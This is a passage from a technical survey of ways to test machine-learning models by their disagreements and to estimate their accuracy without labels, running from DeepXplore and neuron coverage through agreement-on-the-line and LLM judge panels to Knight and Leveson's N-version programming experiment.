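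Golan and colleagues show how far this can go when a search has no realism constraints. They wanted to find out which of nine digit recognizers is most like human vision. For each pair of models, they started from random noise and used gradient ascent to make a picture in which, say, model A would see a 7 and no 3, while model B would see a 3 and no 7. The score they maximized was the smallest of four numbers:

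min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) },

where p_A(7) is A's probability that the picture contains a 7. The score is high only if both models are confident and contradict each other.

When both models were ordinary classifiers, which only learn to map pictures to labels, most of the generated pictures were meaningless to people. Training one classifier on pictures without digits as well did not fix this. It helped if one of the two models had also learned what digits look like, for instance by modelling how the pictures in each class vary. The generated picture was then almost always a recognizable digit, and usually the one that this model predicted.

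Golan and colleagues showed 720 of the generated pictures and 100 ordinary digits to 30 people, who rated how likely each digit from 0 to 9 was to be present. Both the people and the models could rate several digits as likely, or none, so a model that rated a 7 as very likely in meaningless noise was definitely wrong. This is why Golan and colleagues can say that a disagreement always proves at least one model wrong. Most classifiers can't answer "none of these", so they will be wrong about a meaningless picture whatever they output. Such errors matter little to the owner of a system that never receives such pictures.

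Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the number of differences found is a poor measure of test quality for pictures, because tiny changes to one picture that the networks disagree on can produce any number of others with the same cause. Even if 1,900 seeds yield 1,900 photographs that the networks disagree on, the disagreements may all come from one weakness, such as poor performance in dim light.

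### Neuron coverage and its critics

The term for unused neurons was meant to prevent this kind of repetition. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates:

coverage(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|,

where T is the set of tests, N the set of neurons and t the threshold. It imitates code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Code coverage is useless for neural networks, because nearly every input runs the same code. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, ten random inputs executed every line but never activated more than 34 per cent of the neurons.

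They also showed that coverage is somewhat related to what the network is doing. In a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, a typical picture activated about 84. Two pictures of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two pictures of different digits.

Their evidence that coverage makes the tests more varied is weaker. In three runs on digits, switching on the coverage term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of differences found, from 871 to 776 in the first run. The researchers accepted this because "diversity" rose by 7 to 30 per cent. But they measured diversity as the average distance between a generated picture and its seed, and they allowed only lighting changes. The measure therefore reflects how much brighter or darker the pictures became, and is little evidence of whether they exposed different faults.

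Another problem with neuron coverage is that it depends heavily on the activation threshold, which makes it hard to use as a sign that testing is finished. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, reran DeepXplore's code and found that two pictures were enough to activate every neuron in LeNet-1 at a threshold of 0. They still found many disagreements after reaching full coverage. At a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues had found that all 10,000 MNIST test pictures covered only 58 per cent of LeNet-1's neurons.

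The largest study of whether coverage helps is *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020). They added a term that raises coverage to two standard methods of making adversarial examples, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, with over 200,000 pictures in total. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the number of errors exposed in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Test sets with higher coverage also tended to have less natural pictures, with a negative correlation in 44 of 64 results. The study counted successful attacks on single networks, so it doesn't directly test coverage in a search for disagreement, but its results are no reason to expect coverage to work better there.

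*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that coverage had looked useful because earlier high-coverage tests came from searches for errors, and the searching rather than the coverage probably found the faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites several studies that fit this explanation. They found that coverage correlated with errors when the tests included adversarial inputs, but found no significant correlation for natural inputs.

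Researchers have since proposed many replacements, and these are disputed too. One of the best known, Neural Coverage (NLC), dates from 2023 and uses no threshold. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order alone lowered the score by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

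### Searching without access to the networks

DeepXplore needs the parameters of every network to calculate gradients. A company that rents a model over the internet sees only the model's outputs. DiffGAN needs only these outputs, provided they include the probability of each class.

DiffGAN generates its pictures with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of 100 random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. After training, the generator's pictures are usually fairly realistic. DiffGAN searches among the lists of numbers, so it doesn't need a seed picture.

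The search imitates evolution. It starts with 100 random lists, generates their pictures and runs both models on each picture. It then keeps the best lists, combines pairs of them, makes small random changes and repeats the process until time runs out. It archives any picture on which the models disagree.

Two scores decide which lists are best. The first is the distance between the two models' probabilities, plus 1 if their top classes differ. Without the added 1, a picture on which the models agree can outscore one on which they disagree. Suppose one model gives "car" 90 per cent for a picture and the other gives it 55, with the rest going to "face". The distance is about 0.49, although both models output "car". If they give "car" 55 and 45 per cent for a second picture, the distance is only 0.14, although their outputs differ. Adding 1 raises the second picture's score to 1.14, so it ranks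 above the first.

The second score rewards pictures that are unlike those already in the archive. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested each score alone and both together. For one pair of models that classify small colour photographs, an hour's search using only the first score found 109,146 pictures the models disagreed on, many of them near-duplicates. Using only the second score, the search found 14,538 varied pictures. Using both, it found 80,700 that were nearly as varied.

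Across eight pairs of models, DiffGAN found about four times as many pictures on which the models disagreed as DRfuzz, an earlier tool that alters seed pictures, did in the same time. The researchers also checked how many of the pictures a person could label, which many papers on such tools don't do. After automatic filters had removed the least realistic pictures, three people judged samples from six pairs. They accepted 71 to 91 per cent of DiffGAN's pictures and 58 to 82 per cent of DRfuzz's. So even with a realistic generator and two filters, 9 to 29 per cent of the sampled DiffGAN disagreements were about pictures with no clear answer.

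For the digit models, the researchers also had people label the valid pictures. Both models gave wrong but different labels for 10 to 14 per cent of DiffGAN's pictures. For the pair with accuracies of 99.26 and 99.50 per cent, the first model was wrong on 88 per cent of the disputed pictures and the second on 26 per cent. The generated pictures greatly exaggerate the gap between these models, since the first made only about one and a half times as many errors as the second on the ordinary test set.

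DiffGAN is also limited by its training data, which consists of the existing test pictures and some rotated, shifted or otherwise altered copies. Its generator can produce new digits, but it is unlikely to produce a kind of picture that is missing from that data, such as a clown.

Newer tools mostly keep this approach. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, which goes back to seeds but replaces the long search with a single step. An encoder compresses a seed, such as an 8, into a short code. LATTE moves this code part of the way towards the code of a picture from another class, such as a 9, and turns the result back into a picture. Repeating this with many target pictures gives many variations on the 8, and LATTE can keep those on which two models disagree. A long step produces something between an 8 and a 9, about which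 models may reasonably disagree. Duan and colleagues report that the pictures stay close to their seeds, but they measured this only when testing one model at a time, not when looking for disagreements between two.

Other researchers are moving from GANs to diffusion models, which produce pictures by gradually removing noise. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports that diffusion models give much more faithful and stable results. These generative tools have largely replaced DeepXplore's way of making pictures, and few researchers would now rely on its original coverage measure, but the idea of treating disagreement between models as the sign of a fault has lasted better.

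### Inputs for language models

DeepXplore's method is hard to apply to text. A program can make a pixel 1 per cent brighter, but it can't make such a small change to a word, and replacing the word may change the right answer. Researchers therefore use language models to write many inputs, and keep those on which the tested models disagree.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as following the task and serving the business, and had three language models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve leading models of the time answered the requests. Another model rated each answer from 0 (strongly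 against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the researchers measured disagreement by the spread of the ratings. Of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of the models.

These requests have no answer key, but OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The researchers had three language models decide by majority vote whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with it. An answer counted as a failure if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

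| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those that divided the twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Those that divided the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Disagreement among the OpenAI models raised the chance of finding at least one failure from 24 to 82 per cent, so it is an effective filter, though all five answers were acceptable in the other 18 per cent of disputed cases. The researchers examined cases where all five models failed and often found the fault in the document, which contained contradictory or ambiguous principles. The judges had trouble with the document too, and any two of them agreed only about 70 per cent of the time.

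Other studies show that a search for disagreement between language models can easily turn up trivial differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes an attempt to find the exact tokens at which two models' predictions diverge most. The differences were mostly in formatting, such as how to write a heading. In *Doc2CI* (2026), language models wrote configuration files from descriptions, and a program scored the files against a reference. The researchers examined 86 cases in which some models scored very well and others very badly. In 51 of them, the reference was a short fragment, and the low-scoring models had written a complete and often valid file around it. Only 18 cases involved really broken output.

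A tester with thousands of disputed prompts also needs to group related ones. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) presents a method for identifying the types of prompt on which two models that generate text or pictures behave differently. The method addresses the problem that neuron coverage was supposed to solve, but it works on the prompts and outputs instead of the neurons.

A disagreement is easier to interpret when the tester controls how the models differ. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) compares copies of one language model run at different numerical precisions, so any disagreement must come from rounding.

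Language models that write programs can also write inputs that tell the programs apart. *BACE* (2026) shows a language model two candidate programs that have behaved identically on every test so far, along with the tests that both pass, and asks for a script that generates inputs likely to separate them. If an input produces two different outputs, BACE saves it as two tests, one for each output. At most one of these tests can be correct, and BACE relies on later comparisons with other programs and tests to remove incorrect ones.

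## Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

To estimate how often models are wrong, a tester needs ordinary inputs instead of ones chosen to make the models disagree. The disagreement rate on ordinary inputs gives a lower bound on two models' combined error rate. With at least three models and an assumption about how their errors are related, the tester can estimate each model's error rate without labels.

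### Three classifiers and three agreement rates

Take two yes-or-no classifiers, i and j, with error rates eᵢ and eⱼ, and suppose that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right and when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer. Their agreement rate is therefore

aᵢⱼ = (1 − eᵢ)(1 − eⱼ) + eᵢeⱼ = 1 − eᵢ − eⱼ + 2eᵢeⱼ.

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives an expression that factorizes:

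2aᵢⱼ − 1 = 1 − 2eᵢ − 2eⱼ + 4eᵢeⱼ = (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ).

The quantity 1 − 2e is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 for one that guesses by tossing a coin, and −1 for one that is always wrong. Write r for it, and c for 2a − 1, so that cᵢⱼ = rᵢrⱼ. A single pair of classifiers gives one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough. Three classifiers form three pairs, which gives three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ leaves only the first classifier:

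r₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃.

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of inputs, 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so r₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64 and r₁ = 0.8. The first classifier's error rate is (1 − 0.8)/2, or 10 per cent. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives r₂ = 0.6 and r₃ = 0.4, so the other two error rates are 20 and 30 per cent.

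The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make the error rates 90, 80 and 70 per cent. Three classifiers that bad would agree exactly as often as the good ones. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach*, point out this symmetry and break it by assuming that most of the classifiers do better than chance. This is a safe assumption for classifiers trained with reasonable care.

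The estimate is also noisier than one from labels because it depends on three measured rates. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error for the first classifier is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point if all 1,000 had labels. The tester needs about seven times as many unlabelled inputs as labelled ones for the same precision, which is usually worthwhile.

### When the errors are not independent

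Now suppose that 5 per cent of inputs fool all three classifiers, and that on the other 95 per cent they behave as before. The first classifier's true error rate rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5 per cent. But the classifiers always agree on the inputs that fool them all, so the agreement rates rise too, to 75.3, 67.7 and 63.9 per cent. The equations then give these results:

| Classifier | True error rate | Estimated error rate |
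|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 33.5% | 27.9% |

The first classifier has become much worse, but its estimated error rate has fallen slightly. The tester cannot detect this from the three agreement rates, because three unknowns can be chosen to fit three equations. A fourth classifier would add a check, since c₁₂c₃₄ should then equal c₁₃c₂₄. But if the fourth also misclassifies the same 5 per cent and is 80 per cent accurate on the rest, the two products are 0.141 and 0.139. A tester with a few thousand inputs could not tell that difference from chance.

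Real networks can share far more errors than this. Jiang and Baek found that two networks trained with different random seeds disagree with each other about as often as each is wrong, if the networks' combined confidence matches how often they are right. Two yes-or-no classifiers that disagree this often share half their errors. If three such classifiers are each wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, the equations give an error rate of 5.3 per cent, about half the true rate.

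Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) raises a different objection in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*. Researchers in this field usually assume that errors are independent within each true category. For example, among photographs of faces, one classifier's error makes another's no more likely, and the same is true among photographs of cars. The agreement equation requires errors to be independent over all the photographs together, which doesn't follow from independence within each category.

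Suppose half the photographs show faces and half show cars, and each classifier gets every car right but 20 per cent of the faces wrong. Each has an overall error rate of 10 per cent. Any two of them are both wrong on 4 per cent of the faces, which is 2 per cent of all the photographs. If their errors were independent across all the photographs, this would be 1 per cent. When one classifier is wrong, the photograph must show a face, so another is more likely to be wrong too. The equations give an error rate of 8.8 per cent instead of 10. The problem disappears if the classifiers are equally accurate on both categories.

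Corrada-Emmanuel also argues that the square root in the solution should have aroused suspicion. On a finite test, each true error rate is a whole number of errors divided by a whole number of inputs, so an irrational estimate proves that the independence assumption failed. When the errors are exactly independent over all inputs, the root comes out as a fraction, as 0.64 did above. The argument is correct but of little practical use, because even well-separated classifiers will show a little correlation by chance on any real test. None of Corrada-Emmanuel's own experiments produced a test without it.

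Corrada-Emmanuel's alternative keeps more of the data. Three yes-or-no classifiers can produce eight patterns of answers, and the tester counts how often each occurs. There are seven unknowns: the share P of photographs that show faces, and each classifier's accuracy on faces (p) and on cars (q). The share that all three call faces, for example, is

P p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − P)(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃).

Solving the equations leaves two candidate answers, the true one and its mirror image. If the errors are correlated, the equations may give an impossible result, such as an accuracy above 100 per cent, a warning that a majority vote never provides. In experiments on three datasets, the estimates that passed such checks were sometimes accurate to about 1 per cent, but Corrada-Emmanuel says that even small correlations remain hard to handle.

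Corrada-Emmanuel's equations can give a plausible answer that is wrong. If the two categories are equally common and the classifiers do equally well on both, the example with 5 per cent of shared failures fits the equations perfectly, but they give the wrong error rate for the first classifier, 9.9 per cent.

### Estimates from many classifiers

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating several doctors' error rates from their answers alone. It starts with a guess at the right answers, usually the majority vote, and calculates each doctor's error rates against it. It then makes a new guess, giving more weight to the more reliable doctors, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. If the first guess was bad, the method may end with a poor solution.

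Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, found a more direct calculation. They write each answer as +1 or −1 and compute the covariance of each pair of classifiers, a measure of how much their answers vary together. If errors are independent within each category, the covariance of classifiers i and j is

qᵢⱼ = (1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1),

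where π is a classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true positives and on true negatives. The class imbalance, b, is the share of inputs that are positive minus the share that are negative.

Like an agreement rate, the covariance between two classifiers is the product of two numbers, one for each classifier. A table with this structure is a rank-one matrix, and spectral methods recover the numbers from its leading eigenvector. The diagonal entries, which compare each classifier with itself, don't fit the pattern, so the method has to fill them in. Twenty classifiers form 190 pairs, so chance variation in any one pair matters less than it does with three classifiers.

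The eigenvector ranks the classifiers by balanced accuracy but doesn't give the accuracies, because b is unknown. Suppose the balanced accuracies are 90, 80 and 70 per cent, and 80 per cent of the inputs are positive. Then b is 0.6, and every covariance is 0.64 times what it would be with classes of equal size. A tester who assumed equal classes would calculate balanced accuracies of 82, 74 and 66 per cent, which are in the right order but all too low.

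Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, showed how to find b as well. They compute a similar covariance for each group of three classifiers:

Tᵢⱼₖ = −2b(1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(2πₖ − 1).

Dividing this by the three classifiers' numbers from the pairwise table leaves −2b/√(1 − b²). In the example the result is −1.5, so b = 0.6. The method then uses b and the share of inputs to which each classifier answers yes to calculate that classifier's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives. The estimates become exact as the number of inputs grows, if most classifiers do better than chance and the errors of any three classifiers are independent within each category. Jaffe and colleagues prove that with more than two categories, averages and pairwise covariances are generally not enough to work out which categories each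 classifier confuses.

Parisi and colleagues also considered the case where some classifiers form a "cartel" meant to steer the result towards its own target. The table of covariances is then a mixture of two patterns, one from the honest classifiers and one from the cartel, so in principle the cartel shows up in the table. Their method of combining the answers also withstands a small enough cartel better than a majority vote does. Models that learned the same mistakes from the same data could act as a cartel unintentionally. If every model belongs to the cartel, the table contains only one pattern and looks just as it would for honest classifiers, but it measures how well each model matches the shared target instead of the truth.

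Platanios and colleagues have tried to rely less on independence. Their 2014 work treats the error rates as the solution to an optimization problem, with the agreement rates as its data. The 2017 paper adds logical relations between categories. Its main example is Never Ending Language Learning, a project whose classifiers decide whether a noun phrase names a city, an animal and so on. If one classifier accepts "hamster" as a city and another accepts it as an animal, at least one is wrong. Similarly, anything that is a cat must also be an animal.

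The method turns these relations into rules and finds the error rates and answers that best satisfy them. It allows some violations, because a name like "Buffalo" can be both a city and an animal. On four datasets, the estimates came within a few per cent of the true accuracies. The rules can expose some errors that agreement hides. For example, if every city classifier accepts "hamster", their answers still conflict with those of the animal classifiers. The method only works for tasks whose categories constrain each other, and somebody has to write down the constraints.

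### Agreement on new data

Testers often have labels for one dataset but need to know a model's accuracy on another. For example, a hospital may have labelled its own tissue slides and want to know how well a classifier will perform on another hospital's slides. Researchers had already noticed that when each model's accuracy on the new data is plotted against its accuracy on the original data, the points often lie close to a straight line. But drawing this line requires labels for the new data.

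In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted agreement instead, which requires no labels. Each point on their graph is a pair of neural networks, placed by how often the two agree on the original data and on the new data. They found that when the accuracies lie on a line, the agreement rates do too, and that the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. They tested this on more than 20 benchmarks with hundreds of networks.

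Both axes use the probit scale, which spreads out rates close to 0 or 100 per cent. On this scale 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and about 98 per cent becomes 2. If Φ⁻¹ denotes the conversion, the prediction is

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = s Φ⁻¹(accuracy on original data) + t,

where the slope s and the intercept t come from the agreement line. For small photographs with artificial fog, the slope is 0.870 and the intercept −0.239. A network that is 95 per cent accurate on clear photographs is at 1.645 on the probit scale, so its predicted position in fog is 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, or 88.3 per cent. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4 per cent.

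Baek and colleagues' best version, ALine-D, also uses a given model's agreement with each of the others, and needs at least three models. The table compares ALine-D with the naive method of using the agreement rate as the accuracy. R² measures how closely the agreement points follow a line, where 1 is a perfect fit. The errors are averages in percentage points.

| New data | R² of agreement line | Error of ALine-D | Error of naive method |
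|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, collected again (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| Another such collection (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.996 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| General photographs, collected again (ImageNetV2) | 0.993 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Small photographs with fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Small photographs with snow | 0.974 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Satellite pictures | 0.995 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Tissue slides | 0.226 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
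| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

A tester can see without labels that agreement in the last two rows doesn't fit a line well, and therefore knows not to trust those predictions. Baek and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage over other methods. However, the estimates can be wrong even when agreement fits a line well. The fit for CIFAR-10.2 is almost perfect, but the average error is nearly 4 points because the agreement and accuracy lines have different slopes. With random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other models that are not neural networks, agreement often follows a line too, but its slope and intercept don't match those of the accuracy line.

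The networks can also be snapshots of a single network, saved at intervals during training. When Baek and colleagues applied the method to such snapshots, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. So the owner of a specialised model could use the method without finding anyone else's model.

It was less clear whether the method would work for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks through a short period of further training called fine-tuning. Copies fine-tuned from the same foundation model have nearly everything in common, so on unfamiliar data they might all make the original model's errors and keep agreeing as their accuracy falls.

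*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports experiments with three ways of making the copies differ: giving each copy a different random starting point for its final layer, showing it the training examples in a different order, and training it on a different tenth of the examples. The table shows ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score.

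| New data | Random final layer | Different order | Different examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted small photographs | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Only the random final layer reliably made the two lines match. With the other methods, the copies agreed almost as often on new data as on the original data. The image classifiers' agreement rates still lay on a clear line, so a tester who checked only for a line would have accepted accuracy predictions that were much too high. Even the random final layer left an error of nearly 15 per cent on corrupted photographs. The researchers also combined models fine-tuned from several foundation models, and on language tasks the two lines matched even though those foundation models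 had been trained on different text.

The theory also suggests that the match depends on what the models have in common. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, analysed a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. They compared pairs of networks that share their training data, their first layer or neither. Whether disagreement falls on a line depends on what the networks share and on how large they are relative to the data. Where there is a line, its slope matches that of the error line, but its intercept may not, so every prediction could be off in the same direction. Ridge regularization, a common technique for keeping parameters small, makes the relation only approximate. These results apply to networks that output numbers and to data that follow a bell curve, but experiments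 on real pictures were broadly consistent with them.

### Language models that grade each other

Agreement rates only work when answers either match or don't, which excludes summaries, legal analysis and many other tasks people give language models. For these tasks, researchers can have the models grade each other's answers and then rank the models by those grades.

In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) present a system that starts from a task description, which may be a single line. Models from a pool take turns as teacher, student and judge. The teacher decides how the questions should vary, writes questions that cover the combinations, and sets the grading criteria. For questions about drug interactions, it varied the severity, the mechanism and the patient's condition. The students, which are the models under test, answer the questions, and a panel of judge models from different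 companies scores each answer.

The simplest ranking uses each student's mean score, but CoEval can also weight the scores without using labels. A judge gets more weight the more its scores agree with the rest of the panel's. A question gets more weight the more the students' scores on it vary, because a question that every student answers equally well doesn't help to rank them. Before normalization, student m's total is

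Σᵢ dᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ sₘᵢⱼ,

where sₘᵢⱼ is judge j's score for the student's answer to question i, wⱼ is the judge's weight and dᵢ is the question's.

Apartsin and Aperstein tested this on thirteen models, from GPT-4o down to Llama-3.2-1B, using science questions with known answers. They compared each ranking with the true order of accuracy using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They then repeated the test with an extra judge that scored at random.

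| Scoring method | Correlation with true order | With a random judge added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Judge weights only | 0.92 | – |
| Question weights only | 0.94 | – |
| Both weights | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Out of 78 pairs of models, about five were in the wrong order with both weights, and about nine with the plain mean. This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy because the models differed greatly in ability and each question had one right answer. The questions came from existing datasets, so the test shows that the scoring works but not that a teacher can write good questions. The paper presents one question as realistic even though it concerns a pregnant woman who is taking oral contraceptives.

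In a related test, three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged 573 answers to science questions. Their verdicts were the same on every question and had a correlation of 0.86 with the answer key. Apartsin and Aperstein interpret this as independent convergence on the right answers. But the correlation wasn't perfect, so the verdicts sometimes differed from the key, and each time all three models gave the same differing verdict. Some of these cases may be faults in the automatic matching of answers to the key. Because the models never disagreed, comparing their verdicts can't show which, and using three judges on these questions was no better than using one.

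The paper's main conclusion is that the composition of a panel matters more than its size. With the two judges that agreed best, the panel's reliability, a measure of how consistent its average score is, was 0.70. Adding a third judge that agreed less lowered it to 0.45, and a fourth lowered it to 0.40. The standard formula for the reliability of k judges is

R = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄),

where r̄ is the average correlation between two judges. Working backwards, r̄ fell from 0.54 with two judges to 0.14 with four, more than the extra judges could make up for. However, this kind of reliability measures only whether judges agree with each other. Two judges with the same prejudice would also score highly.

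Weighting judges by agreement works well when the bad judges make unrelated errors. Apartsin and Aperstein added six judges that scored at random to a panel of four, and the weighted result did not get worse. But when they added five bad judges that all shared one systematic error, the bad judges outnumbered the four good ones and received all the weight, which reversed the ranking.

Apartsin and Aperstein therefore recommend judges from different companies, arguing that such judges are unlikely to share errors. Their direct evidence for this is limited. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to mark long answers down and the small model SmolLM2 tended to mark them up, so averaging over a panel of four almost eliminated the effect of length. But the judges from different companies also differed in ability, as the paper acknowledges, and the experiment can't separate the effect of company from the effect of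 ability.

The paper describes three other label-free methods from 2026. Two, by Qian and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, jointly estimate each judge's reliability and the ranking of the models from judgments about which of two answers is better. The third, CARE, by Zhao and colleagues, is meant to separate the true quality of an answer from other features that influence several judges at once. This addresses shared errors more directly than weighting by agreement does.

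A ranking for one task may not hold for another. CoEval ranked six models on mathematics, code explanation, clinical reasoning and legal analysis, and three different models came first across the four subjects. GPT-4o mini was first in clinical reasoning and fifth in mathematics. Each subject had only 25 questions, so chance probably explains some of the differences. When the researchers resampled the questions, the winner in code explanation stayed first only 60 per cent of the time.

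### The right order and the wrong error rate

Ranking models correctly is easier than finding out how often they are wrong. In the example where all three classifiers misclassify the same 5 per cent of inputs, every estimated error rate is about 5 percentage points too low, but the order is right. A tester can therefore use the estimates to choose the best of the three, but a tester who accepts error rates of up to 12 per cent will approve the first classifier, whose true error rate is 14.5 per cent.

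A CoEval score can show how accurate a model is only if the grading amounts to marking answers right or wrong. The science questions were graded that way, and the scores of three student models were within about 2 percentage points of their true accuracies. In legal analysis, GPT-4o mini scored 0.982 out of 1, which means the judges thought its answers met the criteria well, not that 98.2 per cent of them were correct.

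Even the ranking of the models is reliable only if shared errors affect them all about equally. Suppose model A is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, and B and C are each wrong on 15 per cent. A's errors are independent of the others', but B and C are wrong together on 10 per cent of inputs. A then agrees with B on 78 per cent of inputs, and with C on the same proportion, while B and C agree with each other on 90 per cent. The equations give error rates of 18.7 per cent for A and 5.3 per cent for B and C, so the best model is ranked last because it doesn't share the others' mistakes.

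## Errors that models share

The estimates in the previous section are inaccurate when models make the same mistakes. How often that happens can't be measured from agreement alone, so someone has to check the outputs against reliable answers. The best-known experiment of this kind used ordinary programs instead of learned models.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

By the early 1980s, supporters of N-version programming had proposed testing safety-critical software cheaply by accepting every output on which two versions agreed. In 1986, Knight and Leveson pointed out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that two earlier experiments had treated agreement as proof of correctness, so they could have missed any number of shared errors.

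Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, write the same program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the 241 results it produced for each input with those of a reference program, which had already run on several million test cases.

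The programs were very good. Six never failed, the average one failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs, and the worst on just under 1 per cent. To find out whether they failed independently, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more should fail on the same input by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the probabilities that none fails, that exactly one fails and that more than one fails are

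P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇),

P₁ = P₀ [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)],

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

Over n tests, chance should produce about nP_more joint failures. The test statistic measures how far the observed number K is from this, in standard deviations:

z = (K − nP_more) / √(nP_more(1 − P_more)).

If the 27 programs had failed independently, a million tests would have produced about 126 joint failures. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. The z statistic was 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level. On two inputs, eight of the programs failed together.

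Some pairs shared far more failures than this average suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, they would probably have shared none.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes it fail in borderline cases. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several students forgot that the angle they form can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The researchers blame gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry rather than the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

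Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several former students criticised the experiment. They argued that better development methods would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that a NASA-led group, which included one of these critics, rejected independence too, using 20 programs from four universities. They add that programs can fail together even when their faults look unrelated and are in different parts of the code. (Language models have since made extra versions cheap to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with them again.)

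Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure whenever two programs were wrong on the same input, even if their outputs differed. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, objected that a vote gives a wrong result only when the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson reasonably replied that a safety system without a majority has failed anyway. The objection matters more in testing, because a tester who compares two programs will notice if they are wrong in different ways. The 1,255 joint failures are therefore an upper limit on the number of inputs with a shared error.

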